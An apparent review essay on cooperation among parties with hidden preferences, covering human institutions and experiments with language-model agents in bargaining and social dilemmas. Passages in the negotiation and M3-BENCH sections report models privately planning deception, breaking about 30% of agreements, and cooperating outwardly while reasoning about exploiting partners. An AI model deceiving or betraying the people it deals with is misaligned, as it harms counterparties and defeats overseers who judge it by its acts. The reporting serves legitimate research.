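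Suppose Anna is ordering furniture from Bo. Getting her way is worth 80 to her on the delivery date and 20 on the colour, while for Bo the values are reversed. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 50. If she decides the date and he decides the colour, each gets 80. This is the same kind of exchange as linking decisions about films, but people think of it only if they suspect that their priorities differ. Assuming that interests are opposed can even lead to a worse agreement on issues where both sides want the same thing. If Anna and Bo both want delivery in May but each assumes that the other wants September, they may compromise on July. A 1996 review of 32 experiments by Thompson and Dennis Hrebec found that negotiators failed to notice shared interests about half the time, and in about a fifth of cases agreed on something that both liked less than an available alternative.

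### Language models as buyers and sellers

Developers now want language models to bargain for people, and researchers have begun to test how models bargain when each side's valuation is hidden from the other. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a buyer and a seller take turns making offers, each with a message and a formal price. Each knows only its own limit, so neither can tell at first whether any price would suit both. At a minimum, an agent should never accept a deal that leaves it worse off, but models sometimes do. In 2025 Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models haggle over consumer goods and found that some buying agents exceeded their budgets or overpaid. They also found that users with stronger models tended to get better deals.

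Failed negotiations are harder to judge. If buyers' values and sellers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all pairs have nothing to gain from trading, and even the best rule without a subsidy completes only nine in sixteen of the worthwhile sales. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore compares models with a benchmark bargainer that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. This comparison can separate losses caused by hidden information from losses caused by poor bargaining. The paper measures how often the models agree, how many rounds they take, and how much of the possible gain they secure, with and without a penalty for delay.

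Michelle Vaccaro, Sinan Aral and colleagues organised a 2025 competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share.

Hidden aims cause similar difficulties when no price is involved. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a game of conquest in which four players have secret objectives and make private deals that nobody enforces. Language models reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations. People did so less often, in either 73.5% or 83.5% of theirs (the paper gives both figures). People were also much less likely to promise troops to an opponent, and they won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22% for a mixed group of models playing from the same positions. The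 best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well as the people.

Eagerness to agree can therefore be a weakness when the other side's aims are unknown. When O'Neill and colleagues told the models to negotiate more aggressively, the models' win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Even without that instruction, the models' private reasoning showed an intention to deceive in about a fifth of their negotiations, and they kept only about 70% of their agreements.

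## Institutions among people who differ

Nobody enforced the deals in O'Neill and colleagues' game of conquest, and the language models often broke them. An institution, which is a set of rules and the means of applying and enforcing them, makes it safer to rely on strangers. Often nobody has to learn what the strangers want, because a guard or a judge only has to establish what someone did. A farmer who takes water out of turn can pay the same fine whether he wanted to save his crop or annoy his neighbour.

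### Sharing water in Valencia

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation canals for a century or more. Many theorists expected such communities to ruin whatever they shared unless a government took it over or divided it into private property. One of her cases is the dry plain around Valencia, Spain, where canals carry water from the river Turia to thousands of small farms. Stealing water in a dry season could save a farmer's whole crop.

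When the river is low, the farms along a canal take turns in a fixed order, from the top of the canal to the bottom. When his turn comes, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much water as he needs, with no time limit, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. Nobody can tell exactly when a turn will begin, so the next farmer works close to his gate, where he can see what the one before him is doing.

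The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, who must farm land on that canal and who employs guards to patrol it. The syndics also form a court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. The syndic of the canal where the dispute arose stands aside while the others question the people involved, without lawyers, and decide at once. The court still sits every week, according to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. The University of Valencia reports that the court converts fines set two or three centuries ago into their present value in euros.

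Under the ordinary low-water rule, farmers judge their own needs and nobody else has to. In a long drought, the syndic increasingly decides how long each farmer may have water, putting the crops most in need first. He has to know more about what each farmer wants, but he can look at the crops instead of relying on the farmers' word.

Books of fines from 1443 and 1486 survive for Castellón, which had a similar system. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or one for every 125 chances. Even if guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers would have passed up about 97% of their chances. Yet the fines were usually a small fraction of what a thief could gain. Ostrom's explanation is that people will follow a rule as long as they can see that others do, and that farmers who keep watch protect their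 own turn as well as the common supply. Farmers, rather than guards, brought roughly a third of the cases.

*Not only peasants* (2017), a historical study, has since challenged this picture, arguing that the Valencian communities changed over time and were not self-governing. The Christian conquest of the thirteenth century broke with earlier arrangements, and by 1597 the governor of the kingdom had to approve the rules of one canal. Members included knights, lords and artisans as well as peasants, and all three deputies that canal's community appointed in 1493 were knights and lords. This weakens the case as evidence that peasants can govern themselves. It is better evidence that people of very different rank can share water under common rules, though it does not show that they had an equal say in those rules.

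### Eight principles and how well they hold

The long-lived communities had very different rules, but Ostrom found eight features they tended to share. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these against 91 later studies. (Their working paper, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), had counted 112 studies.) They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies. Where the evidence allowed, they recorded whether each case was a success or a clear failure and whether each principle was present. A case fits a principle if it succeeded with the principle present or failed with the principle absent.

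| Principle | Example from Ostrom's cases | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | In Valencia, the right to water belongs to particular pieces of land | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | An inventory of 1507 lists the common lands of the Swiss village of Törbel | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. Rules suit local conditions | Valencia has separate rules for plenty, low water and drought | 25 | 5 |
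| 2b. Costs are in proportion to benefits | In Törbel, owners usually give work or fees according to how many cattle they send to the meadows | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | The citizens of Törbel vote on the village statutes | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Someone monitors users and the resource | In Japanese villages, mounted "detectives" patrolled the common land | 50 | 13 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | A Valencian syndic who allocates water unfairly can lose his job | 35 | 3 |
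| 5. Penalties increase with the offence | Penalties in Japanese villages ranged from a gift of sake to banishment | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | The Valencian court sits every Thursday | 32 | 10 |
| 7. The government accepts the users' right to organise | Swiss cantons treat the alpine associations as legitimate | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Large systems have several layers | The Valencian syndics decide together when to start the low-water rules | 34 | 17 |

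The clearest result is that monitoring works better when the monitors are users themselves or answer to them. Cox and colleagues compare two forests in Nepal. In Jylachitti, households paid two guards and checked their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much timber.

All of this evidence is correlational, and many of the 77 cases contain no information on several of the principles. Causation can also run in reverse. Agrawal and Chhatre examined 95 community forests in India in 2006 and found that forests with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition.

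Critics object most often to the principle of clear boundaries. In the Sahel, neighbouring groups of herders use overlapping areas and negotiate access as they need it, so a strict list of members would get in their way. Clear boundaries can also work by excluding outsiders. Under Törbel's law of 1483, foreigners who bought land in the village had no right to the common pastures unless the existing inhabitants admitted them.

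Most of the people in these cases also wanted much the same things from the resource, such as water, hay or timber, and knew that their neighbours did. They knew less about how badly a neighbour needed water in a given week or how tempted he was to steal it. Rules about turns and quotas deal well with that kind of ignorance, but they are harder to agree on when people want to use the resource in different ways. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began to compete with the traditional fishing communities in the 1990s. There was no effective way to settle the dispute, and in 1999 four people were shot.

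### Merchants who wrote letters

A merchant in Cairo could not watch his agent in Sicily the way canal farmers can watch each other. The economist Avner Greif studied how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa, dealt with this problem in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters survive because a synagogue in Old Cairo kept its discarded papers. In papers from 1989 and 1993, Greif argued that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired agents from among themselves, shared news by letter, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member and not yet paid compensation.

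Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 10, has no other source of income, and values each season 0.9 times as much as the one before. If he steals, he gets 10 instead of his wage for that season. If another merchant would hire him the next season at the same wage, he loses only that one season's wage, so only a wage of 10 or more will keep him honest. If nobody would ever hire him again, he loses all his wages from that season on, which are worth 10 times one season's wage, so a wage of 1 is enough.

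Greif argues that merchants have a reason to turn away an agent with a bad name even if he has never harmed them. Such an agent has little future work to lose, so he would need a higher wage than others to stay honest. In one of Greif's examples, from about 1055, merchants as far away as Sicily broke off business with Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement. They resumed it only after he had compensated the merchant concerned.

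In 2012, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reread the documents and concluded that none of Greif's examples showed such a coalition. In their view, the Maghribi traders put pressure on one another much as other medieval merchants did, dealt with outsiders, and went to court when agents broke agreements. Greif replied in the same journal that they had relied on a few unrepresentative documents and had confused quarrels between partners with disputes between merchants and agents. He offered counts from the letters to show that courts played only a marginal part in controlling agents.

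Both sides accept that traders cared about their reputations, but they disagree about whether the whole group punished a cheat and whether it could do so without courts. This is hard to settle from the letters, because a merchant who quietly switched agents had no need to write down why. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that reputation helped, but much weaker evidence that it was enough by itself.

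Reputation lets merchants judge an agent by what he has done for others, so all they need to know about his aims is that he wants more work. But they must agree on what counts as cheating. An agent who sold pepper at a low price may have taken a bribe or arrived when the market was full, and a merchant reading about it in Cairo had to judge which was more likely. Shared customs and language made this easier for the Maghribi traders. In a 1994 paper, Greif contrasted them with the Genoese, who had looser ties and came to rely more on formal contracts and courts. These institutions cost more, but they let merchants employ people from outside their own circle.

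### Letting each group punish its own

People in neighbouring communities may meet often but be unable to tell the other community's members apart. If a man from the next valley steals a sheep, the owner may know only where the thief came from. James Fearon, whose work on war the previous section discussed, and David Laitin analysed this situation in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) to explain why violence between neighbouring ethnic groups is rare compared with the number of groups that could fight.

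In Fearon and Laitin's model, people repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with members of their own group and of another group. They know how each member of their own group has behaved, but they cannot tell outsiders apart. Cooperation between the groups can survive in two ways. In a spiral equilibrium, one offence by an outsider leads everyone to stop cooperating with his whole group, and fear of this deters offences. Under in-group policing, the victim's group does not retaliate because it expects the offender's own group to identify and punish him.

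The two arrangements differ most when people make mistakes. Suppose people from two villages meet in pairs 50 times a week, and each person cheats or seems to cheat once in a thousand meetings. There will be an offence about every ten weeks. If each offence stops cooperation for ten weeks, the villages will be in conflict about half the time. Under in-group policing, only the offender suffers and everyone else goes on trading.

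The punishment need not be severe. With the payoffs used earlier, a person who exploits an outsider gets 5 instead of 3. If his next meeting is with someone from his own group, who exploits him in return, he gets 0 instead of 3. He is better off cooperating with the outsider as long as the next meeting counts for more than two thirds as much as this one. Outsiders need to know only that his group polices its members, and don't need any information about him or his reasons.

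The offender's own group has to do much more. It must learn of the offence, identify the offender and be willing to punish him for harming someone outside it. A group that gains little from the other group has less reason to do this, and its leaders may protect a popular offender. The victim's group may be unable to see whether anyone was punished and have to take the other group's word for it. In-group policing also gives a group considerable power over its own members, including those who disagree with its rules.

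### Sanctions in the laboratory

Ostrom's villagers had made or inherited their rules, so the effect of sanctions is hard to separate from the rest of their history. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people will choose to live under sanctions. In each of 30 rounds, their 84 participants picked one of two public-goods games. Each player had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6, as in the typical version described earlier. In one of the two games, players could then spend tokens to reward or punish others. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

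Only about a third of the participants chose the version with sanctions at first, but over 90% were in it by the last round. Contributions there averaged about 18 of the 20 tokens over the whole experiment, compared with about 3 in the version without sanctions, where they eventually fell almost to zero. Many people who had contributed little before moving began to contribute a lot as soon as they moved, and some also began to punish others. Everyone could see the average earnings under both sets of rules, so they had good evidence about which worked better.

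Sanctions can also fall on people who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a public-goods experiment with 1,120 people in 16 cities around the world. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In every city, players punished those who contributed less than they did. In some, they also often punished people who had contributed as much or more, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. When punishment was possible, contributions averaged 18 of 20 tokens in Boston but less than 6 in Athens.

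Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where surveys showed more tolerance of tax evasion and similar behaviour. Revenge may explain part of it. Players did not learn who had punished them, but a low contributor could guess that it was a high contributor. Strangers can interpret the same fine differently, because players could not learn from the fine alone what they had done wrong. A player who thinks low contributions are wrong will see a fine as a correction, while one who does not may see it as an attack.

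Reward and punishment both increase cooperation on average. In 2011, Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined 187 results from experiments with incentives. Punishment raised cooperation by about 0.7 standard deviations and reward by about 0.5, but the difference between the two was not statistically reliable. In a 2024 meta-analysis of institutions in social dilemmas, Shuxian Jin, Giuliana Spadaro and Balliet also found that institutions that reward cooperators or punish those who don't cooperate generally increase cooperation. However, Balliet and Van Lange found in 2013, from studies in 18 societies, that punishment worked better where people trusted one another more, so it seems to work least well in low-trust societies, where strangers would need it most.

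In most of these experiments, everyone earned money in the same way and knew that the others did. Players did not know how selfish or fair-minded their partners were, but they could be confident that their partners would dislike being fined. The experiments are good evidence that sanctions work when motives are hidden, but they do not test sanctions among people who disagree about which actions are helpful.

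### Is diversity the obstacle?

Economists have often found that ethnically diverse places provide fewer public goods, such as schools and wells. This might be because people from different groups want different things, care less about each other, or find it harder to hold each other to an agreement. Only the last explanation is mainly about enforcement.

James Habyarimana, Macartan Humphreys, Daniel Posner and Jeremy Weinstein (2007) tried to separate these explanations in Kampala, Uganda. They recruited 300 people from a poor and ethnically mixed part of the city. Ethnic groups differed little in which public services they said mattered most. In one game, participants divided money between themselves and others whose ethnic background they could guess from a picture. When the giver stayed anonymous, people were no more generous to members of their own group than to others. When the receiver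 could see who was giving, the more selfish participants gave more to members of their own group. These participants seem to have expected that people in their own group could hold them to account.

Another task tested how easily people could be found. Participants received a photograph and some details of a stranger from the area and had a day to find that person. They succeeded about 43% of the time when the stranger belonged to their own ethnic group and about 28% of the time otherwise. Someone who is easier to find is easier to punish, and may behave better for that reason.

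The Kampala experiments therefore support weaker mutual sanctioning, rather than different preferences, as the explanation. But the participants lived in the same streets, with the same blocked drains and uncollected rubbish, so their wants may have been unusually similar. The results are weaker evidence about groups that may want incompatible things, such as herders and farmers or believers in different religions.

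In a 2005 study of rural Kenya, Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty found a similar pattern. Primary schools in diverse areas raised less money from parents, and their committees imposed fewer sanctions on parents who did not pay. This suggests that better enforcement across groups, for instance through local officials whom each group accepts, could be more useful than trying to make people alike.

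Diversity also has only a weak connection with trust. In 2020, Peter Thisted Dinesen, Merlin Schaeffer and Kim Mannemar Sønderskov combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies of ethnic diversity and social trust. The average partial correlation was negative and statistically reliable, but at about −0.03 it meant that diversity accounted for less than a tenth of one per cent of the differences in trust left after controlling for other factors. The relationship was stronger for trust in neighbours than for trust in people generally. The studies measured ethnicity, not preferences, and people of the same ethnicity can have very different preferences. They give little support to the idea that living among different people makes cooperation impossible.

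### Language models under four institutions

Programs have no villages or family ties, so their designers have to supply any institutions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four institutions across the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. Six language models, told to maximise their own points, played in every combination. Without an institution, the five newer models defected almost all the time, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated in about half of its choices in most of the games.

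Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they met new partners but could see what those partners had done before. In a fuller version, they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. This can matter because a player who defected may have been punishing a cheat.

A mediator is a program that makes the move for any player who hands it the decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A player whose partner uses the mediator therefore gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by acting alone.

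A contract instead requires a player who chooses a certain action to pay the other player. In this game, defecting always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, so having to pay 2 points for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

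The following scores combine all four games, on a scale where universal defection is 0 and universal cooperation is 1. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Institution | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested |
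| Reputation with fuller histories | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these institutions can in theory support full cooperation, although with reputation the guarantee is stronger when players see fuller histories. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium, and the models often failed to coordinate on anything better when their partners kept changing. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history. More information about the past made matters slightly worse. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble using long histories. Reputation is the only one of the four institutions designed for changing partners, so these results are discouraging for cooperation between strangers.

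The instructions gave every agent the exact payoffs to all players for each combination of actions. The experiment therefore shows how well these institutions work when agents know each other's conflicting interests, but not that they work when preferences are hidden. Hiding preferences would weaken some of the institutions more than others.

The writer of a contract has to know how much a player could gain by exploiting a cooperator. If the gain is 4 points, a payment of 2 would not stop the player. A larger payment might, but the agents would have to guess how large, and points would have to be worth something similar to both. The mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs to know only which action is cooperative and that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Even this can be too much to know. The mediators in the experiment chose the same action for everyone who used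 them, which would not have helped Anna and Bo with their parcels, because she had to send honey and he had to send tea.

Both institutions also depended on perfect enforcement. The software carried out every mediator's plan and collected every payment, so no agent could refuse to pay. Agents with different owners would need a third party they all trust to do this.

### Language models and a shared lake

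Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested in 2024 whether language models could manage a common resource without enforcement. In one of their three scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake fills up again. If each takes 15, only 25 tons remain, which grow to 50, too few for another catch of 75 tons the next month.

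Most of the models destroyed the resource within a year, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk between rounds, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The agents all earned income from fish in the same way, so these failures had little to do with hidden preferences. Agents that wanted different things from the lake would first have to agree on what counts as overuse.

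*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later set of tests, includes games with private information. It tested 11 language models and 50 people on 24 mixed-motive games, ranging from single encounters to group dilemmas and games with hidden roles. It scored what the models did, the reasons they gave and what they told others. GPT-5.1's average score for behaviour fell from 93 in the simplest games to 86 in those with hidden information. A reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 still scored 94 for reasoning in the hardest games, but only 58 for communication. The hardest games also depended more on language, so the drop cannot be attributed to hidden information alone. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, graded the reasoning.

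Xie and colleagues also found models that cooperated while their reasoning showed them looking for a chance to exploit their partners. Institutions that judge only acts will treat such an agent as trustworthy until it does harm. Canal guards can accept this, because one stolen turn is a small loss and the thief will need water again next month. The same approach is much riskier when a single betrayal could do lasting damage, or when the agent could leave before anyone penalized it.

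## Conventions and norms as a substitute for knowledge

Guards, courts and contracts are expensive, and strangers often manage without them. Someone who knows a group's conventions can often predict what its members will do without knowing what they want. A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and back with approval or sanctions. A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem and could just as well have been different, such as driving on a particular side of the road. A visitor to a foreign country drives on the same side as everyone else, even when no police are about, because doing otherwise would be dangerous.

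### Meeting in New York

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. The station stands out, and people expect others to notice this too, even though it is no better for meeting a friend than a library or a bar. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

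Focal points work less well when people disagree about which option is best. In one of Schelling's informal surveys, two people won a prize if both named heads or both named tails, and 36 of 42 chose heads. At that rate, two people paired at random would match about 76% of the time. In another version, also informal, matching on heads paid the first player 3 dollars and the second 2, and matching on tails did the reverse. Most people still chose heads (16 of 22 first players and 15 of 22 second players), but a random pair would match only 58% of the time. In 2008 Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in controlled experiments that even tiny differences in payoffs can make people fail to coordinate on an obvious answer.

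The philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how lasting conventions arise without any agreement. People first hit on a solution by chance or because it stands out, and each success makes it stand out more the next time. By his definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Convention* (2007), a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if certain conditions hold and everyone knows that they hold, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

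1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants any last person to follow it if all the others do.
5. Everyone would feel the same way about some alternative regularity if the others followed that instead.

The third condition requires strangers to know each other's preferences only about the outcomes of the situation at hand. Two drivers have to know that neither wants a collision, but not where the other is going. With a convention, agents therefore need to know only a small part of each other's preferences.

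Some later writers relaxed the definition to cover sharper conflicts. The economist Robert Sugden discusses people who want the same object and can either fight for it or give way. Suppose the object is worth 2 and a fight leaves each person with −1. If whoever already holds the object always fights, the other does better to give way and get 0. Each would prefer the other always to give way, so this rule is not a convention in Lewis's sense, but nobody gains by departing from it alone. The rule also decides who gets the object without anyone having to find out who wants it more.

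### Agreed signals

Anna and Bo, who prefer different meeting places, could let a coin toss decide where to meet. If both see the coin and go to the market on heads and the harbour on tails, each has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 if they randomise separately. This is a correlated equilibrium, like the traffic light described earlier. It works no matter how strongly each prefers one place, as long as both would rather meet than miss each other.

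Agents can also learn such patterns. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell presented a simple rule by which an agent switches more often to actions that would have served it better in the past. If everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, even though no agent knows the others' payoffs. Always meeting at the harbour is one of these equilibria, but the rule does not determine which one they reach.

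Learners also have to extend past experience in the same way as each other. Suppose Anna and Bo have met at the market ten times, always in sunshine. On the first rainy day, Anna may conclude that they meet at the market whatever the weather, while Bo may conclude that they meet there only when it is sunny. Sugden argues that existing theories of learning assume that people already agree on which patterns to continue, and that this agreement is a kind of focal point.

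### Surgeons who have never worked together

Loftin and colleagues, whose study of private payoffs appears in the first section, built a mathematical model of a group with established conventions and asked whether a newcomer could fit in. In one of their examples, an experienced and an inexperienced surgeon operate together at a hospital. The first number in each cell is the experienced surgeon's payoff.

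| | Inexperienced: fast | Inexperienced: balanced | Inexperienced: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced: fast** | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Experienced: balanced** | 5, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
| **Experienced: cautious** | 3, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

The two surgeons do best if both are cautious. If the experienced surgeon wrongly assumes that the other is experienced too and works fast, they get at most 5 and 4. Surgeons with similar training may sort this out quickly, but a newly installed AI assistant may not know how they do it.

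In the model, two agents play the same game for *T* rounds. Each has *N* possible actions and a private type that determines its payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. A group is "socially intelligent" if its members meet two conditions. The first, consistency, concerns regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by always taking the best single action against the moves its partner actually made. If *u* is the agent's payoff, *a*ₜ its action in round *t* and *b*ₜ its partner's, regret is the largest value, over all fixed actions *a*, of

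Σₜ [*u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)].

A consistent agent's average regret per round is at most a small number ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whoever its partner is. The second condition, compatibility, requires that when two members meet, with high probability each earns almost as much as it would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

This is a limited notion of cooperation. The only equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so two agents who always defect count as socially intelligent in that game. With the payoffs used earlier, before rescaling, two agents who always cooperate each have a regret of 2 per round, because regret doesn't account for how a partner would have responded to defection. The model is therefore useful for studying how agents find a good equilibrium among several, but of little use for studying how they resist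 the temptation to defect.

### The handshake

Loftin and colleagues describe one way for members to meet both conditions. The members share a code that assigns each type a sequence of opening moves, and a convention that assigns each pair of types a good equilibrium.

1. For the first *k* rounds, it plays the opening moves for its type.
2. If its partner's moves match no type in the code, it switches permanently to a safe strategy.
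3. Otherwise, it plays its part in the equilibrium that the convention assigns to the two types.
4. If its regret ever rises above a set limit, it concludes that the partner has departed from the convention and switches permanently to the safe strategy.

Two surgeons might both begin cautiously. If one speeds up over the next few operations and the other does not, they can tell who is experienced. The safe strategy, called multiplicative weights, favours actions that would have done well so far. It keeps expected regret below √(*T* ln *N* / 2), whatever the partner does. With three actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.023 per round.

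The handshake reveals types only if members are honest, and the regret check does not ensure honesty. Suppose the convention sends Anna and Bo to the place preferred by whoever cares more. Bo can make the opening moves of someone who cares a lot, and both will go to the harbour. Anna's regret is zero, because going to the market alone would have earned her nothing. The model assumes that members follow the code, so it does not address the temptation to exaggerate, which limits honest bargaining between strangers.

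### Why a newcomer can fail

An outsider does not know a group's conventions, and Loftin and colleagues prove that knowing only that the group is socially intelligent is not enough to guarantee cooperation with its members. They measure failure by how much less the partner earns than it would have in the good equilibrium that is worst for it.

The proof combines two difficulties: the newcomer may fail the handshake because the opening moves are arbitrary, and the partner's safe strategy may then reveal nothing about what it wants. If each agent's payoff depends only on the other's action, as with the two parents whose children shared snacks, the partner can't affect its own payoff. It therefore has no regret whatever it does, and need not show which action it wants the newcomer to take. A partner who followed win-stay, lose-shift would react, but consistency does not require that. If the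 newcomer has to guess between two actions, it will choose the wrong one half the time and may never find out.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Loftin and colleagues calculate the risk for a simple code. With three actions and a four-round handshake, there are 6,561 possible joint openings. If all are equally likely, a newcomer fails about 99% of the time after seeing none of them and about 84% of the time after seeing 1,000.

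### Imitate, then commit

A newcomer can do better after watching many complete interactions between members. Copying a member throughout would require an enormous amount of data, because a member's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. Loftin and colleagues propose that the newcomer copy members for only the first *m* rounds, then settle on a fixed way of playing and let the partner adapt.

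To choose a fixed strategy, the newcomer picks one of the partner's actions at random, weighted by how often the partner has used each. From then on, it mixes its own actions in the same proportions as it did when the partner took that action. For example, if Anna and Bo alternated between the market and the harbour while Anna was imitating, she tosses a coin to pick one of the two and always goes there.

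If Bo repeated the action that Anna picked, he would do as well on average as he did during the imitation period. His best reply must be at least as good, and because he is consistent, he will do nearly as well as that. But a single lottery has replaced their alternating turns, so one of them may get the less preferred place for the rest of the time.

The partner's expected average loss per round is at most

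δ(*K*) + ε₁ + δ₁ + (1 − *m*/*T*)(ε₀ + δ₀).

Here *K* is the number of interactions observed, ε₀ and δ₀ measure how far partners fall short of perfect consistency, and ε₁ and δ₁ do the same for compatibility. The remaining term is the cost of imperfect imitation:

δ(*K*) = min{1, *N*²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ *m* log *K* / *K*}.

The number of observations needed therefore grows exponentially with the length of the imitation period rather than with the length of the whole relationship. With two actions and two rounds of imitation, about 12,000 observed interactions reduce this term to 0.1. For 100 rounds, the same formula gives a number with more than 60 digits.

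Even so, the improvement may not be enough in practice. Members must already be doing well on average by the end of the imitation period. If a two-round handshake earns them nothing, they need about 20 rounds to bring the average loss from it down to 0.1, and the formula then requires over 30 quadrillion observations. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may be enough. The measure of success also counts only the partner's payoff, so it suits an assistant better than a stranger with aims of its own.

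*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the model to workplaces. In its hypothetical example, a team leader's AI assistant ignores her advice about tact and distributes work unfairly. Her colleagues stop mentioning their personal constraints, and the assistant fails to ask about them. If the assistant learned only from conversations between people, its training data may include no examples of how people behave once they have given up on an assistant.

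### What pointless rules reveal

Conventions such as driving on the right largely enforce themselves. Other norms require people to give something up and often depend on bystanders who punish offenders. *Normative Modules* (2024) points out that such punishment turns a problem of cooperation into one of coordination, because bystanders have to agree on what to punish. Members of a group then need to know whether others will enforce its rules, but they may rarely see this enforcement happen.

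*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that seemingly pointless rules can provide this information. The paper calls a rule silly if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, though the rule may mean a great deal to those who follow it. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke even the feathers and use only dark ones. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers is an outsider whom the others mock.

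In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, agents in groups of 100 know all the rules but not how many members enforce them. When an important rule applies, an agent gains 1 if the bystander is an enforcer and loses 1 otherwise, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are enforcers. When a silly rule applies, the agent neither gains nor loses, but still learns whether the bystander is an enforcer. Enforcers lose a small amount each time they show that they are willing to punish. Agents can leave the group at any time.

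Suppose 60% of members are enforcers and everyone has seen plenty of evidence of this. Seeing one bystander fail to enforce a rule might lower an agent's estimate from 60% to 59%. Silly rules are then only a burden, and groups with more of them shrink faster. After a shock to confidence, the same experience might lower the estimate from 60% to 40% and persuade the agent to leave a group that is still worth belonging to. Silly rules let agents correct such mistakes at little risk. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules and members lost little by showing they were willing to punish, about three quarters of groups survived for the whole simulation, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were enforcers, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, which was better for their members.

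This assumes that the same agents enforce both the silly rules and the important ones. In a town that is strict about dress but tolerates fraud, a visitor who took the strictness about dress as a sign that fraud is punished would lose money. The simulations also add silly interactions without removing important ones, so time spent on silly rules never displaces useful activity.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applied the idea to programs that learn by trial and error. In a fuller 2022 study, Raphael Köster and colleagues had such programs gather berries, some of them poisonous with a delayed effect. The programs learned to avoid poison better when others punished them for eating it. They did better still when a second taboo covered a harmless berry, because it gave them more practice in enforcing rules. This benefit differs from the one in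 the earlier simulations, where agents already knew how to enforce rules and needed only information about each other.

### Newcomers who copy everything

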